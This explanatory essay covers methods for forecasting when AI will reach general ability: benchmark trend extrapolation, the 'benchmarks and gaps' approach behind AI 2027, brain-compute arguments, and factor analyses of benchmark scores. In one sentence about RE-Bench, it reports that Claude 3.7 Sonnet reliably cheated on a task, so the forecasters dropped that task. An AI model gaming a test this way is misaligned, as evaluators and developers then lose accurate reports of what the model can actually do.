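Forecasts from 2026 fit this picture of lopsided ability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete software engineering tasks that are easy to check half the time, even when they would take a person years or decades. This applies only to tasks that are reasonably difficult at most and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the forecast length is closer to hours or days. Predictions this high for one narrow class of tasks suggest that ease of checking matters a great deal. They don't show that other abilities have stopped improving,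 because slower progress on those would produce the same contrast.

### Whatever developers can measure, they can train for

In an online discussion of forecasts that start with a benchmark and then add time for the remaining gaps, a programmer made the related argument that developers target anything researchers can measure in a standard way. Training on a benchmark tends to raise its score more than the wider skill. Developers can also improve measurable things faster because they quickly find out which changes worked. The gaps are whatever lacks a good measure, so a forecaster who assumes that they close as fast as benchmark scores rise will be too optimistic.

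The programmer gave GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, as an example. GPT-4 did little better than guessing, and 18 months later the best models outscored experts. Someone who saw only those results would overestimate how much more useful the newer models were as research assistants, because GPT-4 already knew a lot of science. It lacked something closer to good judgement about a messy situation. The programmer also reckoned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, would beat them in a coding contest but could not do their job for even an hour.

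Unmeasured abilities are clearly not a random sample of all abilities, so the warning that measured progress is a biased guide to them is sound. The size of the bias is an open question, because companies also earn money from work that is hard to measure and can train on people's judgements of it. The claim that unmeasured abilities lag is also somewhat circular, because an ability counts as a benchmark once someone tests it, and the claim then covers only the abilities still untested. Evaluators could test the claim fairly by writing tasks for a neglected ability and trying them on existing models, before any developer has had a chance to train for them.

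Being measurable doesn't guarantee rapid progress either. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked records on seven problems in making algorithms more efficient, including the chess program Stockfish and the training of a small language model. Each problem has a clear score and a long history of improvements. By August 2026 AI had contributed to the records on two of them, but METR found no clear acceleration on any, in contrast to mathematics and the discovery of security flaws. A clear score gives developers something to optimize, but they may still find it hard to improve, perhaps because people had already found the easier improvements.

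### Milestones and shifting definitions

In 2023 Newman tried to explain why AI kept reaching human level on test after test while general AI still seemed decades away to him. He argued that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Engineers can't learn how a driverless car copes with windblown trash until it can stay in its lane, or how it behaves at a fire until it has driven many miles. One such car drove into wet concrete, and pranksters disabled others by putting traffic cones on their hoods, which few people had foreseen.

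In 2023, sixteen years after a promising 2007 contest, Newman wrote that driverless cars still weren't ready for general use. That example is now dated, since by early 2026 Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week. The history supports his claim that early milestones make forecasters too optimistic, but it also shows that a problem can keep proving harder than expected for years and then be largely solved.

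On this account, people have a good reason to change their definition of intelligence after a machine meets it, since they may only then discover what the definition left out. But a definition that changes after every success can protect a view from any evidence. Demski raised this worry about an experiment in which Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write the function's code, which Demski took as a sign of slight creativity. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only attached a label to something it already had, and that this wasn't the important part of forming a concept.

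Demski compared this reply to the "god of the gaps", the habit of attributing to God whatever science hasn't yet explained. "Creativity" could likewise come to mean whatever AI can't do yet. In the calculation above, this would mean deciding after each success that task-specific training had been just as likely as general ability to produce it, so the odds would never change.

Naming a test beforehand avoids this. Demski asked whether someone could build a benchmark of analogies. Benson-Tilsen disliked such requests when people used them to avoid thinking about a claim that was still hard to state, but he named three things that models probably wouldn't do in the next few years. They wouldn't come up with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, do insightful science by themselves, or match the models of the day with 300 times less training data. These predictions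 make his view refutable, although experts would have to judge the first two. METR has since found that mathematical discovery has sped up.

Newman was less specific in 2025. He was sure something was missing because there was still a lot AI couldn't do, but he found it harder and harder to say what. He compared this to the yearly film show at a computer graphics conference, where each year's images looked real until the next year's showed how cartoonish the hair had been. His difficulty is weak evidence at best, because it would arise if the missing abilities were subtle and important, but also if there were just fewer of them left.

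### What follows from not knowing

Benson-Tilsen concludes from the lack of evidence that researchers have most of the necessary ideas that forecasts should be spread out over a long period, which he equates with long timelines. But being unsure how many ideas are missing spreads a forecast over early dates as well as late ones. Suppose a forecaster considers every number of missing ideas from zero to nine equally likely and expects each idea to take four years to find, one after another. The forecast then gives general AI an even chance of arriving within 16 years and a 20% chance of arriving within four.

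Benson-Tilsen's own near-term numbers are much lower. In 2023 he put the chance of general AI at 3–10% within the next 10 to 15 years, with an even chance by roughly 2075. In the later exchange he gave about 0.5–1% for 2030. To get numbers like these, one has to believe that at least one important idea is missing and that such ideas are slow to arrive. He believes both, and thinks most researchers never have such an idea and a lucky one has only one in a lifetime.

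Demski pointed out that fields differ in this respect. A programmer can often make an algorithm ten times faster with several modest improvements, and AI researchers can quickly try an idea to see whether it works. He saw no reason to ignore existing AI progress when estimating how hard the remaining steps will be. Neither of them had direct evidence about how many ideas are missing or how hard they are to find.

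Benson-Tilsen's argument therefore gives much stronger grounds for doubting a confident early date than for believing a late one. Rising scores on short, checkable tasks are weak evidence about abilities that developers neither test nor train, even if AI systems turn out to be close to acquiring some of those abilities. To narrow the range of dates, a forecaster has to identify the missing abilities and find evidence of how quickly each is improving.

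## The case for adding missing abilities to the trend by hand

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, tries to account for missing abilities with a method he calls "benchmarks and gaps". He first described it online in reply to someone who asked for the best argument that general AI would come soon. A forecaster extends a benchmark trend as far as the benchmark goes, lists what AI would still lack at that point, and estimates how long each missing ability will take. A forecaster can use this method while accepting that the trend applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark.

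### From a benchmark to an outcome

The forecaster first chooses a specific outcome. Lifland chose AI that makes AI algorithms improve five times as fast as they would with only AI from 2024 or earlier. He thought this AI would need to automate nearly all research engineering (setting up and monitoring experiments) and judge which experiments to run as well as an average company researcher does.

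Lifland then picked the benchmark closest to that work, METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven automatically scored research-engineering tasks, such as making code run faster. He gave roughly even odds that AI would saturate it by the end of 2025. He listed four main gaps between saturation and the outcome: tasks that take people much longer, tasks with poorer feedback, large codebases, and becoming much cheaper or faster than people. For each gap, he estimated the time needed at the 2024 pace of progress, then adjusted for changes in computing and for AI's own help with research. He thought the fivefold speed-up could quite plausibly arrive by the end of 2028. He called the gap estimates the most important part of the argument, but he was very unsure of them.

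The result depends heavily on whether developers close the gaps one after another or in parallel. Suppose a benchmark will saturate in 12 months and four gaps will then take 3, 6, 6 and 9 months to close. If developers close them one after another, the outcome arrives after 12 + 3 + 6 + 6 + 9 = 36 months. If they close all four in parallel, it arrives after 12 + 9 = 21 months, because only the longest gap adds to the total.

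A forecaster can also add time for a gap that nobody has listed. Lifland later used a median of 5.5 months for this, with an 80% range of 1 to 30 months.

| Length of the unlisted gap | Total if gaps close one after another | Total if gaps close in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| No unlisted gap | 36 months | 21 months |
| 1 month | 37 months | 21 months |
| 5.5 months | 41.5 months | 21 months |
| 30 months | 66 months | 42 months |

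In the parallel case, the unlisted gap matters only if it takes longer than 9 months to close. The chance of that is about 35% if the time needed follows a lognormal distribution with Lifland's range. Allowing for this gap stretches the forecast mostly towards later dates, because an overlooked ability can only add time, possibly years.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates coding and then the rest of AI research within one year. Its supporting forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), applied the method to a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task at a leading AI company 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company could also run 30 copies of it for every engineer on 5% of its computing power.

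Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the RE-Bench tasks, dropping one because models could pass it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. People given eight hours per task had a median score of 0.66, and the best AI scored about 0.6, counting the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. An S-shaped curve through past scores reached 1.5 in 2026, but only because they assumed a ceiling of around 2.0. A physicist who fitted the curve without that assumption found it already flattening near the current scores. The simulation used the forecasters' own date ranges instead of the curve. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, so the forecast relied on judgement even before they added the first gap.

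FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates with the same method. The table gives each forecaster's median for each gap, in months at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
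| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unlisted gaps | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland and Jurkovic defined each milestone as strictly harder than the one before, so the gaps had to close in sequence. If the gaps could close in parallel, Lifland's estimate would fall from 42.5 months to 18. The simulation drew each gap from a wide range and sped up progress as AI began to help with research. It gave median dates of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

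The largest disagreement was about feedback. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explains FutureSearch's view that if a task takes a person six months, developers can hardly build an AI for it in much less time, because producing training examples or checking results may take about as long. Lifland and Jurkovic expected that an AI able to finish month-long projects would already have largely learned to cope with poor feedback.

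Neither side had much data. Lifland multiplied three guessed ranges together, with a language model doing the arithmetic, and got 0.8 to 45 months. Jurkovic had some measurements to use, from METR. On tasks shorter than an hour, AI reached its best success rate on the messier tasks 15 months after it had passed that rate on the tidier ones. On longer tasks, the lag was 7 months. Gap forecasters need measured lags like these, but Jurkovic had only these two comparisons.

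Mistakes in combining the gaps affected the forecast as much as the gaps themselves. In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. In their example, AI should have made research 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The bug had shifted the median by about nine months, more than most of the gaps on Lifland's list. Lifland had already moved his median to March 2030 in May 2025, mainly to account for diminishing returns to research.

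### What replaced the list

AI Futures Project's next forecast, *AI Futures Model* (2025), extends METR's time horizon to a length that the forecasters think is enough to automate all of a company's coding. It has no list of coding gaps. The forecasters separately estimate how soon AI will match the best researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them.

A simpler forecast of this kind, from April 2025, accounted for gaps by raising the required horizon instead of listing them separately. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work but ten years on METR's tasks. He made the figure 20 times longer mainly because real work has poorer feedback and METR had timed people who were not the very best or didn't know the code. His 80% range for the horizon required on METR's tasks ran from one month to 1,200 years, and in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast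 interview, he said people still disagree wildly about the level required.

The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less from new evidence. By early 2026 the forecast dates were getting earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

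In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters added company revenue and a measure they prefer, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. If uplift minus 1 doubles every *T* months, the time needed to go from today's uplift *U*<sub>0</sub> to the required uplift *U*<sub>1</sub> is

$$t = T\log_2\frac{U_1-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months, which gives 5 × log<sub>2</sub> 19, or about 21 months.

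Uplift is based on engineers' real work, so vague instructions and tangled code already lower it, and the forecaster has fewer gaps to add by hand. But uplift is hard to measure. One METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, the forecast is 33 months if present uplift is 1.2 and 13 months if it is 4. Lifland still moves his forecast later to allow for mistakes nobody has noticed. He did the same in 2025, when he forecast a superhuman coder in 2030 although his model's median was December 2028.

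### Gaps that nobody thought of

*Comments on AI 2027* quotes a critic who objects that the method has a poor track record, because people keep discovering new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply acknowledges this danger, citing chess as an example, but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal than RE-Bench is.

Lists of missing abilities differ a good deal. Steve Newman asked experts from AI companies, universities and business where AI would fail at ordinary work such as planning a child's summer activities. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* gives the resulting list, which includes judgement, insight and knowing when to ask for help. The experts broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last barriers. The *AI 2027* forecast, written only a few months later, does not list learning on the job among its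 named gaps. Part of the difference is that Newman's group was considering all work and Lifland only coding. But the experts seem to have been largely right to include learning on the job, judging by the board-game results in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

A reader of Lifland's original answer proposed another missing item, the ability to come up with new concepts, and gave belief propagation as an example. Judea Pearl published this method for calculating probabilities in 1982, but it would have run on a 1960s mainframe, so faster programming wouldn't have produced it any sooner. Another reader pointed out that Robert Gallager had published the same method in 1962, for correcting errors in transmitted data, and an AI that searched the literature could have made the connection. This suggests that some apparent conceptual gaps are partly failures to find and link known ideas. Lifland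 accepted that his method would be of little use to a forecaster if progress depended on new paradigms that benchmarks can't predict.

Forecasters also have to add more by hand as benchmarks saturate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists a 97% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Success there only means matching the average person given eight hours, well short of the score of 1.5 that Lifland and Jurkovic required. But with success rates this high, there is little trend left to extend. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the same model could replace junior researchers.

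### Judging the task instead of the trend

Lifland's method still starts from what AI can do now. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that for tasks AI can't do at all, forecasters should start from how difficult the task is. He considers how much computation the human brain uses, how much training data exists, and how expensive it is to check whether an attempt succeeded, which a developer must know to reward the attempt.

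Erdil argues against extrapolation mostly by citing past failures. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, published a table of what AI could do, and it left out programming, mathematics and image generation. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. He took the 20% of American work, by wages, that language models could affect, assumed that automating 23% of it would be profitable, and applied a cost saving of about 15% to the resulting 4.6%. Erdil finds this reasonable for slightly better chatbots, but he expects AI to learn many tasks outside the original 20% over those ten years.

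He starts instead from the brain, which shows that a cognitive task is possible and roughly how much computation it takes. The brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. AI training runs passed that figure around 2023, and for most tasks there is also enough data. On this reasoning, developers still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

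Evolution found one with at most 10<sup>45</sup> operations, a limit Erdil takes from thermodynamics. Developers have so far used perhaps 10<sup>30</sup>. He treats each further factor of ten as equally likely to be the one that brings success, and expects a thousandfold increase by 2030:

$$\frac{3}{45-30}=20\%$$

Erdil halves this to 10% because the method may be wrong, then says the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The answer is very sensitive to the upper limit. If 10<sup>35</sup> operations were certain to be enough, the same calculation would give 60%.

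### Moravec's paradox

Erdil relies on Moravec's paradox to predict the order in which AI will master tasks. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec and others noticed that computers did well at board games and reasoning problems that adults find hard, but failed at seeing and moving around, which small children do without effort. The usual explanation is that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, so the brain does them very efficiently. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people may be rather bad at it in absolute terms. A footnote in Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* applies this explanation to advanced mathematics, which was of no use to prehistoric people.

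If that is right, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it will be for AI. Eloundou and colleagues concluded in 2023 that jobs needing scientific skills were less exposed to language models. Erdil concluded the opposite about AI in general, because people have no highly efficient built-in method for science. Newman quotes Jack Morris's remark that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it could reliably plan a weekend in Boston. METR found that mathematical discovery has since sped up.

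AI's success in mathematics fits Moravec's paradox, but we would also expect it if developers train AI on whatever they can measure, since a program can check a proof. Work that is recent in evolutionary terms but hard to grade, such as choosing a research direction, would be a better test. Moravec's paradox suggests that AI should improve at such work early, but the difficulty of providing rewards suggests the opposite. Erdil considers both factors but gives no rule for weighing them.

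### Dates, and where each approach helps

Forecasts based on the brain have a mixed record. The AI Futures Project considers it surprisingly good, pointing to Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, and Shane Legg, who since 2001 has given even odds of it by 2028. Those dates still look reasonable, but they haven't arrived yet. Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, then changed the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 forecast, based on the computation needed to train a brain rather than run one, had a median of 2050, 40 years after Moravec's first date.

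Adding abilities by hand has the greatest advantage over a bare trend where AI scores near zero. A straight line through 0% one year and 1% the next reaches 100% a century later, which is almost no help in predicting when AI will master the task. Erdil thinks benchmarks of robotics or remote work would have looked like this in early 2025. If a task has plenty of data and rewards that are easy to obtain, that is a reason to expect rapid progress once it starts, though it doesn't give a date.

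Gap lists do better in forecasts that cover a few years and work the forecaster knows well. Someone who treated the saturation of RE-Bench as the arrival of a superhuman coder would have expected one in 2026. In mid-2026, with the pass rate at 97%, Lifland and his colleagues still thought even a slower and more expensive automated coder was yet to come. They were right to add time for gaps, though this doesn't show that they chose the right gaps or sizes. A forecaster can also use Erdil's factors to size a single gap. Schwarz did this for feedback when he worked out how long developers would need to check a six-month task.

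## Do AI abilities vary along one dimension or many?

How separately AI abilities can vary partly determines whether a forecaster extends a trend, rejects it or adds gaps to it. If the abilities all rose and fell together, a list of gaps would mostly be a list of harder tasks, whereas each gap would need its own evidence if they varied separately. Psychologists have debated the same question about human abilities since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this. His method, factor analysis, also works on a table of AI scores.

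### From scores to factors

The table has a row for each model and a column for each test. A researcher rescales each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that two tests place the models in the same relative positions, while a correlation of 0 means that a high score on one test is no sign of a high score on the other. Real benchmarks correlate strongly. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

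Suppose four invented tests, two of coding and two of writing, have these correlations:

| | Coding A | Coding B | Writing A | Writing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Coding B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Writing A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Writing B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis turns the four test scores into a few combined scores, called components. The best single summary is the average of all four tests, which captures 60% of the variation between models. The difference between coding and writing scores captures another 30%, and the differences within the coding pair and within the writing pair capture 5% each. A component's eigenvalue, written λ, is the amount of variation along it, in units where each test contributes 1. The eigenvalues here are 2.4, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 4, the number of tests.

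Factor analysis in the strict sense also separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each. With one shared factor, the score of model *m* on test *b* is

$$z_{mb}=\ell_b F_m+e_{mb}$$

where *F<sub>m</sub>* is the model's position on the factor, *ℓ<sub>b</sub>* is the test's loading (how strongly it reflects the factor) and *e<sub>mb</sub>* is the remainder. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variation that the factor accounts for.

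Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They shuffle each test's scores separately across the AI models, which destroys any real link between the tests, and keep only the factors larger than those the shuffled scores produce.

There is usually more than one way to describe the same correlations. One researcher might describe the four invented tests with a general factor and a contrast between coding and writing, while another might use two correlated factors, one for coding and one for writing. Both descriptions would be right and would need two dimensions.

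### What the studies found

Early results seemed to conflict. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. They found three factors that accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation, and called them reasoning, comprehension and language modeling, though not necessarily in that order. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation. The benchmarks' average loading on this factor was 0.81.

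The two results are partly compatible. Burnell and colleagues allowed their three factors to correlate, and all the correlations were positive (0.22 to 0.51), so a broader factor could explain them. Their sample was also very small for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted rather poorly, although a second analysis with Bayesian methods grouped the tasks similarly. However, models that had been trained to follow requests, known as instruction tuning, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the language modeling factor, which is hard to explain with a single dimension.

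Later studies mostly found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

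The percentage of variation in scores that the main component explains depends on the choice of tests and models. Krakauer got 90% from five benchmarks and 19 models. Using a broader set of benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the main component explained only about half. The next component barely exceeded the level expected from noise, but the models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest models on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents, Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that developers have to invest in different abilities separately.

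Larger samples also show variation that a general factor doesn't explain. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks. A general factor plus a separate remainder for each benchmark gave the best balance of fit, prediction and simplicity. Instruction tuning was associated with a much higher remainder on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and a lower one on MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. When the researchers ranked models by the general factor alone, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, though about 90% stayed in the top tenth. The highest overall scores therefore depended a good deal on strengths on particular benchmarks, or on noise.

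### What the general factor stands for

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that such factors often reflect model size, the number of adjustable values in a model. Larger models do better at most things, and an ordinary factor analysis doesn't account for size separately, so the effects of size appear as a factor. Testing children aged 5 to 15 in reading, arithmetic and the long jump would produce a similar factor, because older children do better at all three.

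A partial correlation shows how much of a link remains when a third variable is held constant. For tests *x* and *y* and model size *s*, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot s}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xs}\,r_{ys}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xs}^2)(1-r_{ys}^2)}}$$

If two tests correlate at 0.7 with each other and each correlates at 0.8 with model size, their partial correlation controlling for size is (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17. Among models of the same size, those that did well on one test would do only slightly better than average on the other.

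In Kearns's own method, the structured capabilities model, size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores, with some allowance for measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared when Kearns applied the method to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a large public collection of scores. The method also predicted scores on unfamiliar tasks better than observational scaling laws. Hardy and colleagues kept a general factor but also found that it rose steadily with size, while most of the benchmark-specific remainders hardly rose.

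Whether size will keep driving progress matters more to a forecaster than whether the factor is actually size. If developers turn to training for particular tasks instead, the old correlations will be much less reliable, as in the invented example of *x* and *y*.

A factor unrelated to size still may not be a single ability. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor that only summarizes scores from one that causes them, and mentions an explanation the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916. If each test draws on a random 70 of 100 independent skills, any two tests share 49 skills on average, so their scores correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor even though models could differ in 100 separate ways.

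Under Thomson's explanation, a new test that draws on the same 100 skills will correlate with the old ones, so the general factor helps predict scores on it. But if a job depends on skills outside that pool, the test scores don't show how well models would do it, however strong the factor is.

### Effective dimensionality

The share of the largest component ignores how the rest of the variation divides among the others. Effective dimensionality uses all the eigenvalues:

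$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum\lambda\right)^2}{\sum\lambda^2}$$

The effective dimensionality equals 1 if all the variation lies along one component, and it equals the number of tests if no two tests correlate. When every pair of *k* tests has correlation *r*, one eigenvalue is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* and each of the others is 1 − *r*. Four tests correlated at 0.7 have eigenvalues of 3.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, so their effective dimensionality is 4²/(9.61 + 3 × 0.09), or about 1.6. At a correlation of 0.3, the eigenvalues are 1.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and the effective dimensionality is 16/5.08, or about 3.1. The four coding and writing tests have an effective dimensionality of 2.2.

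*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) calculated this number for 22 benchmarks. The six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard amounted to only 1.7 dimensions, and two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically.

Sha and Zhao treat effective dimensionality as a quick check for redundant tests and warn against reading it as a count of abilities. Four tests built from Thomson's 100 skills would also have an effective dimensionality of about 1.6. The measure describes the scores of a particular group of models and can change a great deal when the group changes.

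### What happens when weak models drop out

In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) calculated the effective dimensionality of several sets of benchmarks, first with all models and then with only the half with the highest average scores.

| Benchmarks | Tests | All models | Top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, second version | 6 | 1.9 (458 models) | 2.9 (229 models) |
| First and second versions combined | 12 | 2.1 (295 models) | 4.8 (148 models) |
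| LiveBench | 7 | 2.6 (37 models) | 4.7 (19 models) |
| Epoch AI's collection | 31 | 7.1 (49 models) | 5.7 (25 models) |

On the first three sets, strong models seem to differ in more ways than models in general. Wang also analyzed 4,576 models on the six leaderboard tests and found 1.8 dimensions for all of them and 3.9 for the top tenth. A well-known statistical effect produces the same pattern, so these results alone don't show that abilities become less correlated as models improve.

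Statisticians call it restriction of range. Height and weight correlate well among adults in general and much less among people between 180 and 182 cm tall, because height hardly varies in that group while everything else that affects weight still does. Suppose two abilities correlate at *r* across all models, and a researcher keeps a group in which the spread of the measured ability is only a fraction *u* of its original value. If nothing else about their relationship changes, the new correlation is

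$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With *r* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.3, this gives 0.27/√0.263, or about 0.53. A given rise in the measured ability still goes with the same average rise in the other. The correlation falls only because the unrelated differences are now large compared with the remaining range.

This effect could explain most of the increase on the two leaderboard sets. If all the tests in a set correlated equally and average scores followed a bell curve, keeping only the top half of models would raise effective dimensionality from 1.9 to about 3.5 on the six tests, and from 2.1 to about 4.5 on the twelve. Wang found 2.9 and 4.8, roughly what we would expect if abilities were linked in the same way among strong models as among weak ones.

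The extra dimensions are also hard to tell from noise. With all models included, only one component on each leaderboard set exceeded what shuffled scores would produce. Two components did so among the top half of models on the 12-test set, and none did on LiveBench, with 19 models. Model size explains little of what remains, since removing its effect from the top half's scores raised the figure only from 4.8 to 5.1.

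Effective dimensionality falls in the 31-benchmark set, but this is weak evidence. Many scores were missing, and Wang filled them in with averages, calling the estimate "indicative, not definitive". Small samples also produce chance correlations, which lower effective dimensionality. For 31 unrelated tests, it would be about 19 with 49 models and 14 with 25, so halving the sample could produce a fall by itself.

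Krakauer's finding that the general factor has weakened over time has similar problems. On four benchmarks, the main component's share of the variation peaked at 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, then fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. But the peak comes from eight models and the later figure from only four. With four models and four tests, even unrelated scores would often give a share of around 60%. The later models also scored close together near the top of some tests, which restricts the range of scores. Krakauer suggests a split between reasoning and recall, which is plausible, but these data can't establish it.

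The opposite problem arises when a sample covers many years. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. A correlation of 0.9 across such a sample may mostly reflect newer models being better than older ones. It is much weaker evidence that the best of this year's models on one test will also be the best on another.

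The right sample therefore depends on the forecaster's question. Someone choosing between two current models can learn more from correlations among similar models, where particular strengths matter a lot. The wide sample is more useful for predicting whether a large rise in measured ability will bring a large rise in other abilities, provided future improvements come about in the same way as past ones. The lower correlation among top models is not by itself a reason to expect abilities to stop rising together.

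### Random splits and hidden abilities

Wang tested how much rankings depend on the choice of benchmarks by randomly splitting the 12 leaderboard benchmarks into two sets of six, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, a different model came first on each set. On average, 2.8 of the top five models also differed between the two sets.

That is a good reason to distrust claims about the single best model. But there were 148 models, and the top two were only 0.07 standard deviations apart overall, so small differences between the tests could easily change which came first. The two halves still agreed far more than they would by chance. They shared about 2.2 of their top five models, whereas two unrelated rankings of 148 models would share about 0.2. The result casts little doubt on long-term trends, because old and new models differ much more than models with similar scores do.

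Wang also offers a geometric theory of what benchmarks miss. It compares a benchmark to an X-ray, which shows a solid object from only one direction. A convex body, meaning one without dents or holes, represents a model's abilities, and each benchmark measures the body's width in one direction. If two bodies have almost the same width in *m* directions, their shapes can still differ, within the dimensions that the tests cover, by up to

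$$\varepsilon+C R\,m^{-1/(d_{\text{eff}}-1)}$$

where *ε* is the tolerance of the measurements, *R* is the size of the region the models occupy and *C* is a factor that changes only slowly with *m*. Ignoring those slow changes, halving the second term takes four times as many benchmarks if the effective dimensionality is 3, and 16 times as many if it is 5.

The formula depends on assumptions that the scores can't confirm. Nobody knows whether a model's abilities form even roughly a convex body. A simpler picture, in which a model is a point with one coordinate for each ability, is enough to show that six scores can't determine more than six independent coordinates. The geometry also gives a rate at which the uncertainty shrinks, but that rate is a worst case, and real models may differ much less than the formula allows.

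To estimate how often hidden abilities would reverse a ranking, Wang also needs to know how many hidden dimensions there are and how models vary along them. Estimates of the total number of dimensions ranged from 6 to 184. The usual simplifying assumption is that models vary equally in every hidden direction, but Wang's results conflict on how this affects reversals. According to one theorem, equal variation makes reversals least likely. In a simulation in an appendix, it made them most likely, at 78%, compared with 0% when all the variation lay in one direction. The random splits don't depend on these assumptions and are more convincing evidence, though they cover only abilities that existing benchmarks measure.

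### Abilities that all models lack

Every method based on differences between models misses abilities in which the models don't differ. Suppose a researcher adds a column of scores for running a research group for six months, and every model scores 0. The column's correlation with any other column is undefined, because the formula divides by the column's standard deviation, which is 0. The researcher has to drop the column, and the remaining columns give the same factors as before, even if running a research group is the ability that matters most to the forecast.

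Scores also stop varying at the top of the scale, when a benchmark is saturated, and Krakauer notes that the benchmark then becomes useless for factor analysis. The factors may therefore appear to change over several years because old tests were replaced.

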